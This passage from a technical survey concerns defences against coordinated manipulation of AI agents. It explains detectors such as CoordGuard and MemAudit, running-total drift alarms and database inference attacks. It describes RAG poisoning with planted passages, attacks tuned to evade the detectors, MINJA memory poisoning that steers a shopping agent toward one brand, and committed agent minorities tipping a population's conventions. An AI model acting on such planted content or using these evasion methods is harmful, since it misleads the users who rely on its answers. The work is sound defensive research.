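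Cao and colleagues ran SynchroTrap on Facebook and Instagram. The system counts two actions as matching if they involve the same object, such as a page or an internet address, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions by either account. In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed over 99% of the accounts as malicious. Where a comparison was possible, Facebook's other defences had missed at least 70% of the accounts.

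This is the best evidence that looking for coordination can work at scale, but it relied on large clusters. The security team discarded every cluster with fewer than 200 accounts, because almost all accounts in clusters above that size turned out to be malicious. The 99% figure covers only accounts SynchroTrap caught, and nobody knows how many campaigns it missed.

Mukherjee and colleagues looked for smaller groups. In 109,518 Amazon reviews, they found 7,052 candidate groups of two or more people who had reviewed at least three of the same products. Many were coincidences, since plenty of people review an iPod, an iPhone and an iPad. To separate these from fraud, they measured eight features of each group, including how closely together its reviews appeared, how much its ratings differed from other people's, and how early it reviewed a product. Their algorithm then repeatedly adjusted the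 scores of groups, reviewers and products, so that a group was rated more suspicious if its members belonged to other suspicious groups.

On the groups the judges had labelled, this method had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95, depending on how many judges had to call a group fake. Features for catching individual fake reviewers reached only 0.67 to 0.75, even with a trained classifier or ranking algorithm. The comparison supports judging groups as a whole instead of their individual members, but it somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the judges had received a list of warning signs that included reviews appearing close together, which is also one of the method's eight features.

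### Tests on labelled influence operations

Recent evaluations use accounts that Twitter linked to influence operations, mixed with ordinary accounts that discussed the same subjects. Results vary widely. The best version of Silva and colleagues' method averaged an AUC of about 0.75 across nine operations. It separated one Venezuelan operation perfectly but scored 0.34 on an Iranian one, which means the operation's accounts usually looked less coordinated than the ordinary ones. These figures exclude accounts with too little activity to score, which removed about half of the operations' accounts.

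Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, ask when coordination can be detected. They convert each pair's probability of matching by chance, p, into a score of −ln p − 1, which averages 0 for independent accounts. The signal strength μ is the average score within the coordinated group. For a small group of k accounts among n, the fast tests they analyse succeed when μ exceeds roughly √n/(k − 1).

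With 10,000 accounts, a group of 100 needs a μ of about 1.0, while a group of ten needs 11.1. Typical pairs in the larger group can have a p of around 0.13, which would look unremarkable in isolation, but those in the smaller group need about 0.000006. The formula describes large populations, so it doesn't give an exact limit for small ones, but it explains why Facebook's team could rely on big clusters.

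Iannucci and colleagues then tested seven traces on 26 operations. Their best combination of trace and method had a median F₁ score of 0.62, against 0.39 for the best earlier method. F₁ is high only if most flagged accounts belong to the operation and the detector flags most of the operation's accounts. Their method had an advantage because it was given the number of labelled accounts to look for.

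They also found that a dense cluster is weak evidence of a campaign. With one method of estimating chance, the theory predicted detection would be impossible in 51 combinations of an operation and a trace. A search still found a significantly dense cluster in 47 of them, but the cluster matched the operation better than chance in only 15. People reacting to the same news also cluster, and a clustering algorithm returns a group whether or not there is a campaign.

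### CoordGuard

In the study that introduced the three planted passages, Li and colleagues also built a detector, CoordGuard, which looks for coordination among the passages retrieved for one question. It has no accounts or posting times to compare, so it uses embeddings of the question and the passages. Let sᵢ be the similarity between passage i and the question, and Sᵢⱼ the similarity between passages i and j. CoordGuard first calculates an affinity for each pair:

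Wᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ × min(sᵢ, sⱼ).

Taking the smaller of the two question similarities means that a pair scores highly only if both passages are relevant. CoordGuard then rescales the affinities, because their typical size differs from question to question:

Zᵢⱼ = (Wᵢⱼ − median of W) / (MAD of W + ε).

MAD is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Next, CoordGuard connects every pair with Z above 1. Any connected group C of two or more passages is a component, and its score is

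Φ(C) = D × R × ln(1 + |C|),

where D is the average similarity between the passages in the component, R is their average similarity to the question, and |C| is the number of passages.

Suppose three planted passages each have a similarity of 0.85 to the question and 0.92 to one another. Two honest passages have similarities of 0.80 and 0.78 to the question, 0.76 to each other, and 0.75 to each planted passage. The three pairs of planted passages each have an affinity of 0.782, while the other seven pairs lie between 0.585 and 0.600. The median is 0.600 and the MAD is 0.015, so the planted pairs have a Z of about 12 and no other pair reaches 1. The planted passages form the only component, with a score of 0.92 × 0.85 × ln 4, or about 1.08.

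CoordGuard has two modes. The always-filter mode removes the highest-scoring component whenever there is one. The calibrated gate removes it only if its score exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets using honest retrievals. For example, a threshold at the 80th percentile should affect about one honest question in five.

The always-filter mode removes text from nearly every question because the rescaling is relative. By definition, about half of the pairs lie more than one MAD from the median. Unless almost all of those pairs lie below the median, at least one passes the threshold of 1, however ordinary the passages are. In Li and colleagues' tests, CoordGuard removed a component from 92% of attacked questions and 90% of honest ones, deleting about half of the five passages on average. In this mode, the component therefore only determines which passages to delete and doesn't serve as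 an alarm.

### What CoordGuard gains and costs

In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Attack success rates count only cases where at least one planted passage reached the top five. Always filtering lowered attack success from 0.576 to 0.167. It also lowered accuracy on unattacked questions from 0.328 to 0.192, so the model lost about two in five of its correct answers.

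Without any retrieved passages, the same reader had an accuracy of 0.155 and gave the attacker's answer in 13.8% of cases, presumably because the same model had invented the wrong answers. On both measures, always filtering is closer to switching retrieval off than to undefended retrieval. It gains much of its protection by giving up the evidence that retrieval was supposed to supply.

The calibrated gate is more practical. With embeddings from a different model, Contriever, and a threshold at the 80th percentile, it kept accuracy at 0.315 and lowered attack success to 0.331. The loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. But an attack that succeeds a third of the time is still a serious problem, and higher thresholds let more attacks through. At the 95th percentile, attack success was 0.444.

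Removing planted passages usually doesn't restore the correct answer. Among questions where the attack had succeeded without a defence, always filtering produced the right answer in 21.0%, left the attacker's answer in 12.2%, and led to a different wrong answer in 60.8%. The reader declined to answer the rest. When Li and colleagues refilled the gaps with lower-ranked passages, the share of right answers rose to 40.2%. This worked because the lower-ranked passages contained no planted text. When the team put the deleted passages back among the candidates and refilled by relevance, the attack succeeded again in 75.9% of cases.

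#### Which honest passages it removes

In 80% of the cases where filtering lowered accuracy on honest questions, the answer had come from a single source whose passages had formed the component. For instance, a question about an obscure person may have only one useful article, and the article's paragraphs will naturally resemble each other and the question. Near-duplicates accounted for only 1% of the cases, so removing duplicates first would hardly help.

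Filtering reduced accuracy less on other questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, it lowered attack success from 0.735 to 0.309 and accuracy by only 1.6 points. A developer therefore has to measure the loss of accuracy on the collection the agent will use, rather than take it from a published benchmark.

#### Deleting the same number of passages

Since CoordGuard deletes so much, any deletion might have worked as well. Li and colleagues checked this by removing the same number of passages from each question in other ways. Random deletion left attack success at 0.469, and deleting the least relevant passages left it at 0.571. CoordGuard's choice brought it down to 0.138 on the same questions. (This is lower than 0.167 because the comparison leaves out questions with no component.)

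The gain comes from choosing a component, but the score Φ isn't essential. Choosing the component most relevant to the question gave 0.128, and choosing the largest gave 0.144. Conventional outlier filters did badly because planted passages are close to the question and to each other. Removing isolated passages eliminated all the planted text in only 17% of attacks, compared with 73% for CoordGuard.

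A component needs at least two passages, so a single planted passage should be harder to catch. Li and colleagues confirmed this by varying the number of planted passages while holding the question and the honest evidence fixed. When the filter was always applied, attack success was 0.213 for one planted passage, 0.067 for two and 0.081 for three. Without a defence, it rose from 0.484 to 0.578. An attacker who plants five passages may leave no honest ones for contrast, and attack success with the filter was then 0.383.

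They also repeated the main test with the planted passages in the full collection instead of the shortlist. Fewer attacks reached the reader. At least one planted passage appeared in the top five for 76.6% of questions, and all three appeared, forming a majority, for only 19.9%. When an attack got through, the defence worked about as well as before, reducing success from 0.513 to 0.178.

#### Attacks designed to avoid it

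Paraphrasing made the passages easier to detect. Asking for less coordinated passages worked better for the attacker, raising attack success against the always-filter mode to 0.290. In another test, the attacker generated several candidates and chose those with low CoordGuard scores. Success rose only from 0.180 to 0.219, because the chosen passages still formed components. But the same method defeated a gate set at the 95th percentile. The gate intervened 13% of the time, down from 33%, and attack success reached 0.505.

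The strongest attack also used the reader model when choosing passages, to keep them persuasive. Its success rate rose from 0.59 to 0.74 against an undefended reader, and to about 0.23 when the filter was always on. None of these attackers optimised directly against the complete defended system, so the results cover only moderately informed opponents. All the readers were also small open models.

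The premise-splitting tests are the most informative about what CoordGuard detects. In one, the three passages supported the same wrong answer with incompatible evidence. Without a defence, this made the attack stronger (0.678 instead of 0.558), but always filtering still held it to 0.144. In the other, each passage gave a different wrong answer. CoordGuard found a component in 94.4% of these cases, with an average score of 1.056, compared with 0.950 for passages that agreed.

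If CoordGuard detected agreement, it should have given the contradictory passages a lower score. Li and colleagues explain that it responds to texts that cluster around the question, whether or not their claims match. This makes it harder to evade by varying the argument, but "coordination" overstates what it measures. One model wrote all the planted passages in response to a request for short encyclopedia-style texts about one question, which may explain some of their similarity. An attacker could remove this source of similarity by selecting existing texts by different writers, but none of the tests covers that case.

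### Other filters that look at structure

TrustRAG, GRADA and BiRD also use relationships between retrieved passages. TrustRAG groups passages by their embeddings and removes suspicious clusters, and its second stage compares what remains with the reader's own knowledge. GRADA builds a graph of similar documents and reranks them with PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. BiRD checks whether rankings are consistent in both directions between questions and documents. Li and colleagues ran all three against their own attack:

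| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.576 | 0.328 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.313 | 0.299 |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 0.270 | 0.217 |
| BiRD | 0.182 | 0.222 |
| CoordGuard, always filtering | 0.167 | 0.192 |
| CoordGuard, calibrated gate | 0.331 | 0.315 |

BiRD and the always-filter mode perform similarly, though BiRD is slightly more accurate and slightly less protective. CoordGuard outperforms BiRD when the developer wants to keep most of the accuracy. With both methods tuned to an accuracy of about 0.30, 47.9% of attacks succeeded against BiRD, compared with between 27% and 30% against CoordGuard's gate.

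GRADA took part in a smaller comparison, where its attack success was 0.245 at best and CoordGuard's was 0.153. It did worse as its developers' setting for relevance to the question increased, since planted passages are relevant by design. Another filter, SeCon-RAG, splits the passages into two clusters and keeps the more consistent one. In this attack that was usually the planted cluster, and 40.7% of attacks succeeded. (Methods that take a vote among passages have a similar weakness once the planted ones are in the majority.)

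All these results come from CoordGuard's developers, on an attack they designed, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. The failures of GRADA and SeCon-RAG are more convincing because the attack explains them. Both defenses treat relevance or consistency as a sign of quality, and the attacker has deliberately given the passages these properties.

### Five passages instead of millions of posts

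Detectors on social platforms have far more data than an agent does. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of Chinese-language accounts in Japanese-language discussions on X, draws on 734,173 coordinated accounts and 495 million posts over nearly two years. An agent that retrieves five passages has ten pairs to compare and may never have seen any of the sources.

A test of chance can reveal very little when each source has taken only one action. In the example with four accounts, W and X matched on three links, and only 0.4% of random deals gave them identical sets. If each account had shared only one link, and W and X had chosen the same one, random deals would give them the matching pair one time in six. Some pair would match in every deal, because two accounts must receive the duplicated link.

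Two published detectors of coordination require repeated activity. Silva and colleagues compare an account with others only if it has at least ten qualifying posts. Mukherjee and colleagues require three products in common, and accept that a group that works together only once is hard to detect from its behaviour. Five web pages from five unfamiliar sites would meet neither requirement.

CoordGuard replaces this missing history with the meaning of the text, which is the trace an attacker can change most easily. It still identifies which passages to remove fairly well, but it is much worse at detecting whether there is an attack. Across seven embedding models, its score separated attacked questions from honest ones with an AUC of only 0.657 to 0.740. Those figures are close to Silva and colleagues' average on social media, but the social media method could add several other traces, while CoordGuard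 already uses most of what five passages contain.

### Restoring the missing traces

Some of the information that platforms use does exist for retrieved documents. It just doesn't reach the agent, because the harness usually pastes in the text and leaves the rest behind. A defender could collect it separately:

| Trace | What to compare | An innocent reason for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Site registration | Registration dates, and owners where public | One publisher runs several sites |
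| Hosting | Internet addresses and server accounts | Unrelated sites use the same cloud company |
| Publication time | When a crawler first saw each text | Several newspapers cover the same event |
| Tool and upload logs | Who added each document, and which sources keep appearing together | One employee uploads all of a project's files |

Hosting has the most direct support from earlier work, since SynchroTrap used shared internet addresses to find malicious logins and photo uploads. However, when Cao and colleagues checked who had registered the addresses in the campaigns they found, many belonged to large internet providers, and others to hosting companies such as GoDaddy or to Amazon's cloud service. A match on an address like that is weak evidence unless the detector accounts for how many honest sites use it.

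Publication time has already been used to detect coordination among websites. Pacheco and colleagues mention earlier work, by some of the same researchers, that found networks of sites posing as independent news sources by looking for similar text published within a short time. An attacker can put a false date on a web page, but can less easily change the date when someone else's crawler first recorded it. Timing helps most when no obvious event explains it. Ten articles published together are more suspicious if they cover one supplier's valves than if they cover an election result, which naturally prompts many articles at once.

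Tool logs could supply the history that a single retrieval lacks. If the same four obscure sites appear together for many questions and always support the same company, a defender can treat them the way Mukherjee and colleagues treated people who kept reviewing the same products. The log has to cover many questions, and preferably many users, because a campaign aimed at one question will appear in it only once.

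Combining traces should help in theory. Iannucci and colleagues prove that M independent and equally informative traces lower the signal needed for detection by a factor of √M, so four traces would halve it. Their data showed a smaller benefit. On average, only 1.34 of the seven traces were available for a given pair of accounts, and different parts of an operation used different traces. Retrieved documents would probably have similar gaps, since many site owners are anonymous and a PDF may have no reliable date.

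Registration, hosting and log data were not tested on documents retrieved by an agent in any of these studies, so the gain remains a guess. The obstacles also depend on who runs the collection. A company that builds its own knowledge base can require a login for every upload and keep the record, but a purchasing agent that reads reviews has no access to such records. As Mukherjee and colleagues note, reviewers' internet addresses are private to the site that hosts the reviews, so the marketplace is much better placed than the agent to look for a coordinated group. The marketplace could run the check and attach a warning to the reviews it sends to agents. Even then, if a seller opened ten accounts, posted one review from each and abandoned them, the marketplace would have only the accounts' creation dates and internet addresses to compare.

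## Keep a running total: salami fraud and slow drift

A seller who posts ten reviews from ten accounts, using each account once, leaves little evidence of coordination. But the seller gains only if the reviews together change a decision, so a defender can try to measure how they add up. The defender chooses a quantity to total, such as money or failed logins, and a key, which is what events must have in common to count towards the same total, such as a customer, server or supplier. The total can then trigger an alarm even if no single event looks unusual. Choosing the right key is most of the difficulty.

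### Ten million dollars in small charges

In March 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, asked a court to stop a salami fraud. *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010) describes unauthorised charges of between 20 cents and $10 on more than 1.3 million credit and debit cards, totalling more than $10 million over about four years. Only about one victim in 1,300 complained to the agency. A judge froze the defendants' assets pending a trial, though the FTC noted when announcing the case that a legal complaint is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

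The obvious defence is to add up suspicious charges on each card, and it would have failed, because the fraudsters generally charged each card only once. The money did accumulate elsewhere. More than 100 fake merchants placed the charges, and the proceeds went to 16 companies, which the FTC lists as having at least 323 bank accounts between them. Dividing $10 million by these numbers gives a rough idea of what each choice of key would have revealed:

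| Key | Number | Average total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Card | 1.3 million | $8 |
| Bank account | 323 | $31,000 |
| Fake merchant | 100 | $100,000 |
| Receiving company | 16 | $625,000 |
| Whole operation | 1 | $10 million |

A business account that takes in $31,000 over four years is unremarkable, and so is a merchant with $100,000 in sales. An investigator had to combine these totals to see the size of the fraud, and could do so because the fraudsters had left some links. They used debit cards tied to the receiving companies' accounts to pay for setting up the fake merchants, and forwarded the merchants' phone numbers to a mobile phone registered in Belarus.

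Cash reporting shows why the period matters too. US banks have to report large cash transactions to the government, and for decades the threshold was $10,000. Someone with $45,000 in cash might make five deposits of $9,000 instead. This is called structuring, and it is a crime when the purpose is to avoid the report. To counter it, the rules require the bank to add up the cash that one person brings in during one business day. The quantity is cash and the key is the person, so visiting five branches in an afternoon doesn't avoid the report. Five deposits on five different days would still pass unless the bank also keeps a longer total, but a restaurant that takes in $9,000 in cash every night would produce the same record.

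### Slow password guessing

Attackers who guess passwords face a similar limit, because many servers block an internet address after too many failed logins. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) contains a reader's report of an attack that avoided this limit. Over 32 hours, a server received 216 login attempts, 138 of them from unique addresses, and never more than 20 in an hour. The attacker tried usernames in order, starting from "aaa", and the machines took turns almost perfectly.

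Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, looked for such attacks in eight years of login records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They counted failed logins across the whole site instead of by address, in blocks of 100 login attempts. Blocks work better than hours because two failures out of four attempts in a quiet hour are much weaker evidence of an attack than 25 out of 50 in a busy one. Without an attack, a block averaged about 7 failures, with a standard deviation of 4.24.

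To turn these counts into an alarm, they used a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Let xₜ be the amount by which item t exceeds the normal average. The running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k),

and the alarm sounds when Sₜ rises above a threshold h. The allowance k makes the total tend to fall when nothing is wrong. Resetting negative totals to zero means that a long quiet period doesn't build up credit that an attacker could use later. The usual advice is to set k to half the shift that one wants to detect.

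Suppose each item's score is independent and has a variance of 1, and an attacker shifts the average from 0 to 0.3. Set k = 0.15 and h = 15. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of items before an alarm as

(e^(−2δb) + 2δb − 1) / (2δ²),

where b = h + 1.166 and δ is the average of x minus k. During the attack δ is 0.15, and the alarm takes about 86 items. Without an attack δ is −0.15, and false alarms come about every 2,700 items. A per-item filter with the same rate of false alarms would need a threshold of about 3.37, and would take about 950 items to flag anything during the attack. Adding up the scores is therefore eleven times faster in this example, although it uses exactly the same scores.

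Raising the threshold makes false alarms much rarer but delays detection only slightly, as Javed and Paxson's calculations show for k = 5 and an attack that adds ten failures to each block:

| Threshold | Blocks until a false alarm | Blocks until an attack is detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 144 | 3 |
| 20 | 3,720 | 5 |
| 30 | 99,548 | 7 |

They chose 20. The laboratory had about five blocks a day, so this should mean one false alarm roughly every two years. (Javed and Paxson write that it means two a year, which doesn't fit their own figures.) At that setting, an attacker could also make up to 45 guesses a day and probably not trigger the alarm.

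The detector flagged 99 periods, of which nine were false alarms. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns, and in two of those campaigns the attackers guessed a password. The laboratory had apparently never noticed one of those break-ins. The attacking machines averaged only about two attempts per server per hour, so a limit on each server would have missed them. Counting each machine's activity across the network would have revealed many of the campaigns, but three were too slow for that to work.

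The site-wide total shows when something happened but not who did it, so Javed and Paxson removed the busiest machine from each flagged period and checked whether the alarm remained. In about three quarters of cases it didn't, and they discarded these as the work of a single machine. In the rest, they looked for machines that had tried the same servers or usernames. Social platforms search for coordination in a similar way, but here the running total had already narrowed the search to a few days of records.

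### What an agent could add up

For an agent, the most direct running total is how far its inputs have moved a decision. It is convenient to measure this in log odds, because Bayes' rule then becomes addition. The purchasing agent's fifteen notes about supplier A each have a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so each adds 0.095 to the log odds, for a total of 1.43.

Whether CUSUM would catch this in time depends on how much honest notes vary. Suppose they shift the logarithm with a standard deviation of 0.32, or likelihood ratios of around 1.4 in either direction. The attacker's push is then 0.3 standard deviations per note, as in the worked example, and the alarm takes 86 notes on average, but the agent switches suppliers after about fifteen. Lowering the threshold from 15 to about 3.6 would cut the average delay to fifteen notes, but false alarms would come about every 40 notes.

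This is a serious limitation for an agent that works alone. A company that runs agents for many customers can do better by adding up the notes about each supplier across all its agents. If an attacker sends notes to a hundred agents at the same pace, the shared total reaches 86 notes before any agent has received its second. Totalling by supplier instead of by agent is the same change of key that reveals the card fraud, where no single card had a useful total.

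A key can also be too broad. If the attacker wrote only one in ten of the notes in a total, the average shift would fall from 0.3 to 0.03, well below the allowance of 0.15. Alarms would come about every 1,500 notes instead of every 2,700, and nobody could tell from one alarm whether an attack was under way. A developer might keep several totals, for instance by user, source and topic, but false alarms could then come up to three times as often.

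Decisions are not the only thing that can drift. A developer could also track the preferences in an agent's memory and the permissions it has collected:

| Quantity | Possible key | Baseline | Honest reason for a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of a decision | The supplier or other subject | Answers from a saved copy of the memory | The supplier improved |
| Change in stored preferences | The source of the entries | What the user has said directly | The user's taste changed |
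| Growth in permissions | The person or service that asked | What the user first granted | A new task needs more access |

Permissions are probably the easiest to monitor. The software records them exactly, and they should rarely grow without the user's knowledge. Preferences are harder because they have no natural unit, and many change for good reasons.

The record has to continue across sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that planting a memory looks like a normal write in one session, and exploiting it looks like a normal read in another, so neither session contains evidence of both. It describes a system, SSGM, that monitors the stability of long-term memory and vetoes updates that break preset consistency rules.

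Memory sources that belong to the same attacker also need to be merged under one total. Otherwise, an attacker with five accounts would have five small totals instead of one large one. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das consider attackers who control a few user accounts, an outside feed or a compromised writer within the organisation. They argue that coordinated attacks show up in metadata, while existing defences look only at content, so part of their detector reads the metadata of a batch of entries.

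#### The effect of the whole memory

Adding up the effect of each note as it arrives can miss notes that matter only in combination, as in the *MemIncept* attack. To catch these, a defender can compare the agent's behaviour under its current memory with its behaviour under an old copy. Zou and colleagues define a suitable measure, "counterfactual memory regret", though they use it to design attacks. It is the average increase in the agent's losses on later tasks compared with clean memory, where a loss of 0 means the agent met every requirement and 1 means it met none.

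A count of successful attacks can miss how much damage they do. When Zou and colleagues selected memory changes by success rate, success rose by 17.8 percentage points over random choice, but losses rose by only 0.013. When they selected for severity, losses rose by 0.100. A defender who wants to limit damage should therefore add up losses, but this requires rerunning many tasks and keeping a copy of the memory that is known to be clean.

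Finding a clean baseline is difficult, because it requires removing the slow attacks that the detector is supposed to find. Javed and Paxson worked around this problem roughly in their login records by leaving out every machine that had never logged in successfully, since a genuine user nearly always gets in eventually. There's no equally simple sign that a note in an agent's memory is honest. An attacker may write several accurate and useful notes before writing a slanted one.

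### MemAudit

*MemAudit* adds up harm by memory entry, after somebody has noticed that an agent misbehaved. For each harmful event, it removes one of the memories that the agent had retrieved, runs the task again and checks whether the harm still occurs. The score of memory m is

influence(m) = Σ [harm in the original event − harm without m],

summed over all the harmful events. Harm is either 1 or 0, so the influence of an entry is simply the number of harmful events that stop when it is gone.

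*MemAudit* combines a memory's influence score with an inconsistency score, which is high when the memory contradicts others on similar subjects. It puts both scores on a common scale, weights influence at 0.6 and inconsistency at 0.4, and deletes the memories with the highest combined scores.

The test used an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker plants records in the agent's memory through ordinary conversations. One set of records made the agent give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions containing the word "food". Another made a shopping agent buy a particular brand when asked for a toothbrush. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the audit cut the question attack's success rate from 70% to zero when 20% of the memory was poisoned, and the shopping attack's from 83.3% to zero when 15% was poisoned. Deleting the same number of entries at random left the success rates at 74.0%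 and 87.3%, respectively.

With either score alone, between 28% and 50% of the attacks still succeeded, so the combination was important. But the good results may also depend on the exact weight. When influence had a weight of 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, between 29% and 36% of the attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded. A developer without a set of known attacks to test against wouldn't know which weight to use.

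The method stopped working abruptly when more of the memory was poisoned. With 24% of the shopping agent's memory poisoned, attacks still succeeded between 80.0% and 86.7% of the time after the audit across three models, no better than before it. With 25% poisoned, the question attack's success rate returned to between 40% and 70%. One reason is that removing one planted memory changes nothing if another can cause the same harm, as with the ten supplier reviews, so the measured influence of the removed memory is zero. The planted memories also agree with one another, which makes them look more consistent. *MemAudit* suggests rolling back the whole memory in such cases.

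### Comparing memories with one another

Some defenses check an agent's memories against one another before it acts. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a defense because detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memories when judging each one alone. A stored rule such as "always prioritize urgent-looking emails" is generally reasonable, but it helps an attacker who sends a fake urgent email.

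A-MemGuard has the model reason about the current task once for each retrieved memory. It reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of steps, scores how much each chain differs from the others, and discards memories whose chains differ too much. It saves the rejected reasoning in a separate store of "lessons". Before acting, the agent checks whether its plan resembles one of these past mistakes and revises the plan if it does.

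Wei and colleagues report that this cut attack success by more than 97% in tests on an agent that handles medical records, and by more than 60% for indirect attacks, in which the agent stores its own bad decision and later treats it as a precedent. But the method depends on their assumption that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, describes an attack that defeats A-MemGuard by filling the memory with consistent forged entries until they become the consensus.

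It could even do damage at that point. If three of five retrieved memories are forged, a genuine one is the exception, and its reasoning may end up among the lessons. The agent would then treat correct reasoning as a mistake to avoid. The method also needs several memories to compare. When *MemForm* adapted A-MemGuard for its own tests, it had to skip the check whenever there was only one record.

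A consensus check is poorly suited to catching slow drift because it uses the rest of the memory as its baseline, and a patient attacker changes that baseline. A running total measured from a saved copy doesn't have this weakness if the copy was made before the attack began. Another option is to check entries when the agent writes them. *MEMSAD* (2026) does this in about 2 milliseconds per entry, whereas a consensus check repeats its work for every query. *MEMSAD* recommends using both checks, but doesn't compare them directly because A-MemGuard's code wasn't available at the time.

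### Moving a group through an intermediate step

Drift can also happen across a population of agents. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that a group of agents can settle on a shared word by trying to match one another, and that a committed minority that always uses a different word can convert the whole group. The minority had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population, depending on the model and the words, and the group stayed mixed if the minority was below the critical share.

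In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a minority could do better by first moving the population to an intermediate word. In their game, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last three rounds. For populations built from four open models, Flint and colleagues calculated how large a committed group would have to be to replace any given word with any other.

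In one population, a committed group of 3% was enough to replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Some changes were impossible whatever the size of the group. Since the difficulty depends on the pair of words, an attacker can sometimes replace A with C and then C with B when replacing A with B directly would take a majority or be impossible.

Fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word needed less total commitment than the direct change. Such shortcuts were rarer than they would have been if the same commitment requirements had been assigned to word pairs at random. In another version, the committed agents briefly promoted the intermediate word to unsettle the group, then switched to their real target. In one example, this reduced the share of committed agents needed from 17% to 14%. Fewer than one in five changes had any timing that worked, and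 promoting the intermediate word for too long could leave the group stuck on it.

A monitor should count departures from the original convention in any direction, because support for the attacker's final choice would stay at zero throughout the first stage. It could also keep a total for each agent, because a committed agent repeats its word no matter how its partners respond, and in the staged version the whole committed group changes its word at once. Flint and colleagues note that a few words serve as intermediates on many of the easier routes, so a defender could watch those words most closely.

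The experiment only loosely resembles a real attack on working agents, because the words carried equal rewards, each population used one model, and nobody had evidence for one word over another. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also describes social simulations with language models as still unreliable. The exact percentages probably won't hold in other settings. The warning about intermediate steps is more credible because it assumes only that some changes are easier than others.

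### Honest learning also drifts

The main objection to running totals is that a useful agent is supposed to change. If supplier A really does improve, fifteen accurate notes will move the agent's preference just as fifteen slanted ones would. CUSUM would correctly detect a change in both cases but not identify the cause. Freezing the memory would avoid the alarms but leave the agent with outdated information. *MemGuard* (2026), a separate system from A-MemGuard, keeps updating its ratings of stored experiences and retires stale or conflicting ones. It outperformed the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

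Honest behaviour is also less regular than the usual formulas assume. In Javed and Paxson's records, a person who had just mistyped a password was likely to succeed on the next try, while one who had forgotten it was likely to fail again. The share of failures also changed from year to year. Javed and Paxson used a statistical model with extra variation to allow for some of this. Even so, when they removed the attackers from the records, their detector still raised 12 false alarms in eight years, compared with the roughly four implied by their calculated run length. The worked example assumes independent scores and a fixed average, so its figure of 2,700 items between false alarms is likely to be optimistic for an agent.

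A developer can remove some honest learning from the total by subtracting the change that reliable outcomes explain. For the purchasing agent, this would mean adding up the difference between what the notes imply about supplier A and what its delivery dates and refund records imply. If A has improved, the notes and the records should improve together, but if a slanted source is responsible, the notes will become more favourable while deliveries stay the same. The developer can also compare the agent with those of other customers, provided that the attacker isn't targeting them too.

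This works only where outcomes can be measured. A preference for a writing style, or for remote work over office work, has no delivery record, so the alarm can at most prompt the agent to show its user what has changed and which sources contributed. A false alarm every 40 notes or so may be acceptable before a large purchase. But if the agent also asks about every small preference, its user will probably start approving the changes without reading them.

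## Check what the evidence supports: aggregation attacks and unsupported inference

Coordination and drift are indirect signs of manipulation, and honest behaviour can produce either. On a third view of defence, the problem is instead that an agent draws a conclusion its evidence doesn't justify. Ten coordinated announcements of a product recall are therefore harmless if they establish that the recall happened. An agent can still go wrong with seven accurate posts by unconnected strangers if it concludes more than the posts establish.

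Since the 1970s, database security researchers have studied the closely related problem of what someone can work out from several answers that are each safe to give on their own.

### Two permitted totals

Suppose a company lets analysts see salary totals but not individual salaries, and its software answers only questions that cover at least five people. An analyst requests the total for ten members of a department and gets $612,000, then requests the total for all but the newest member and gets $548,000. The difference, $64,000, is the newest member's salary. Both answers are accurate and follow the rule, and neither reveals anyone's salary on its own. Denning and Schlorer's *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* points out that harmless-looking statistics contain small traces of the data behind them, and that someone who combines enough of these statistics can infer facts about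 one person.

Stricter limits on group size don't solve this. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) analyses databases that answer a question only if it covers at least k of the n records and leaves out at least k. Its example is a college with 12 employees and k = 2. An attacker wants the salary of Dodd, the only female professor of computer science. The women's salaries total $90,000, and those of the women who aren't computer science professors total $75,000, so Dodd earns the difference, $15,000.

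The second group of women is a "tracker", which the attacker built from facts already known about Dodd. A general tracker works against anyone. It is any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members, such as the college's seven men. To find the total q(C) for a forbidden group C, the attacker requests two larger totals and subtracts the total Q for the whole database:

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − Q.

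Adding the totals for the two larger groups counts everyone in C twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for the whole database leaves the total for C. With the men as T, Dodd's salary is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000, which is again $15,000.

General trackers are common and easy to find. Denning and colleagues prove that one exists whenever n is at least 4k and the records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. If the values in each category are equally likely, often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers, so an attacker can find one by guessing. Raising k helps little, because a pair of trackers can still work when k is a third of n, even though the database then refuses every question about fewer than a third of its records.

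### Auditing the questions

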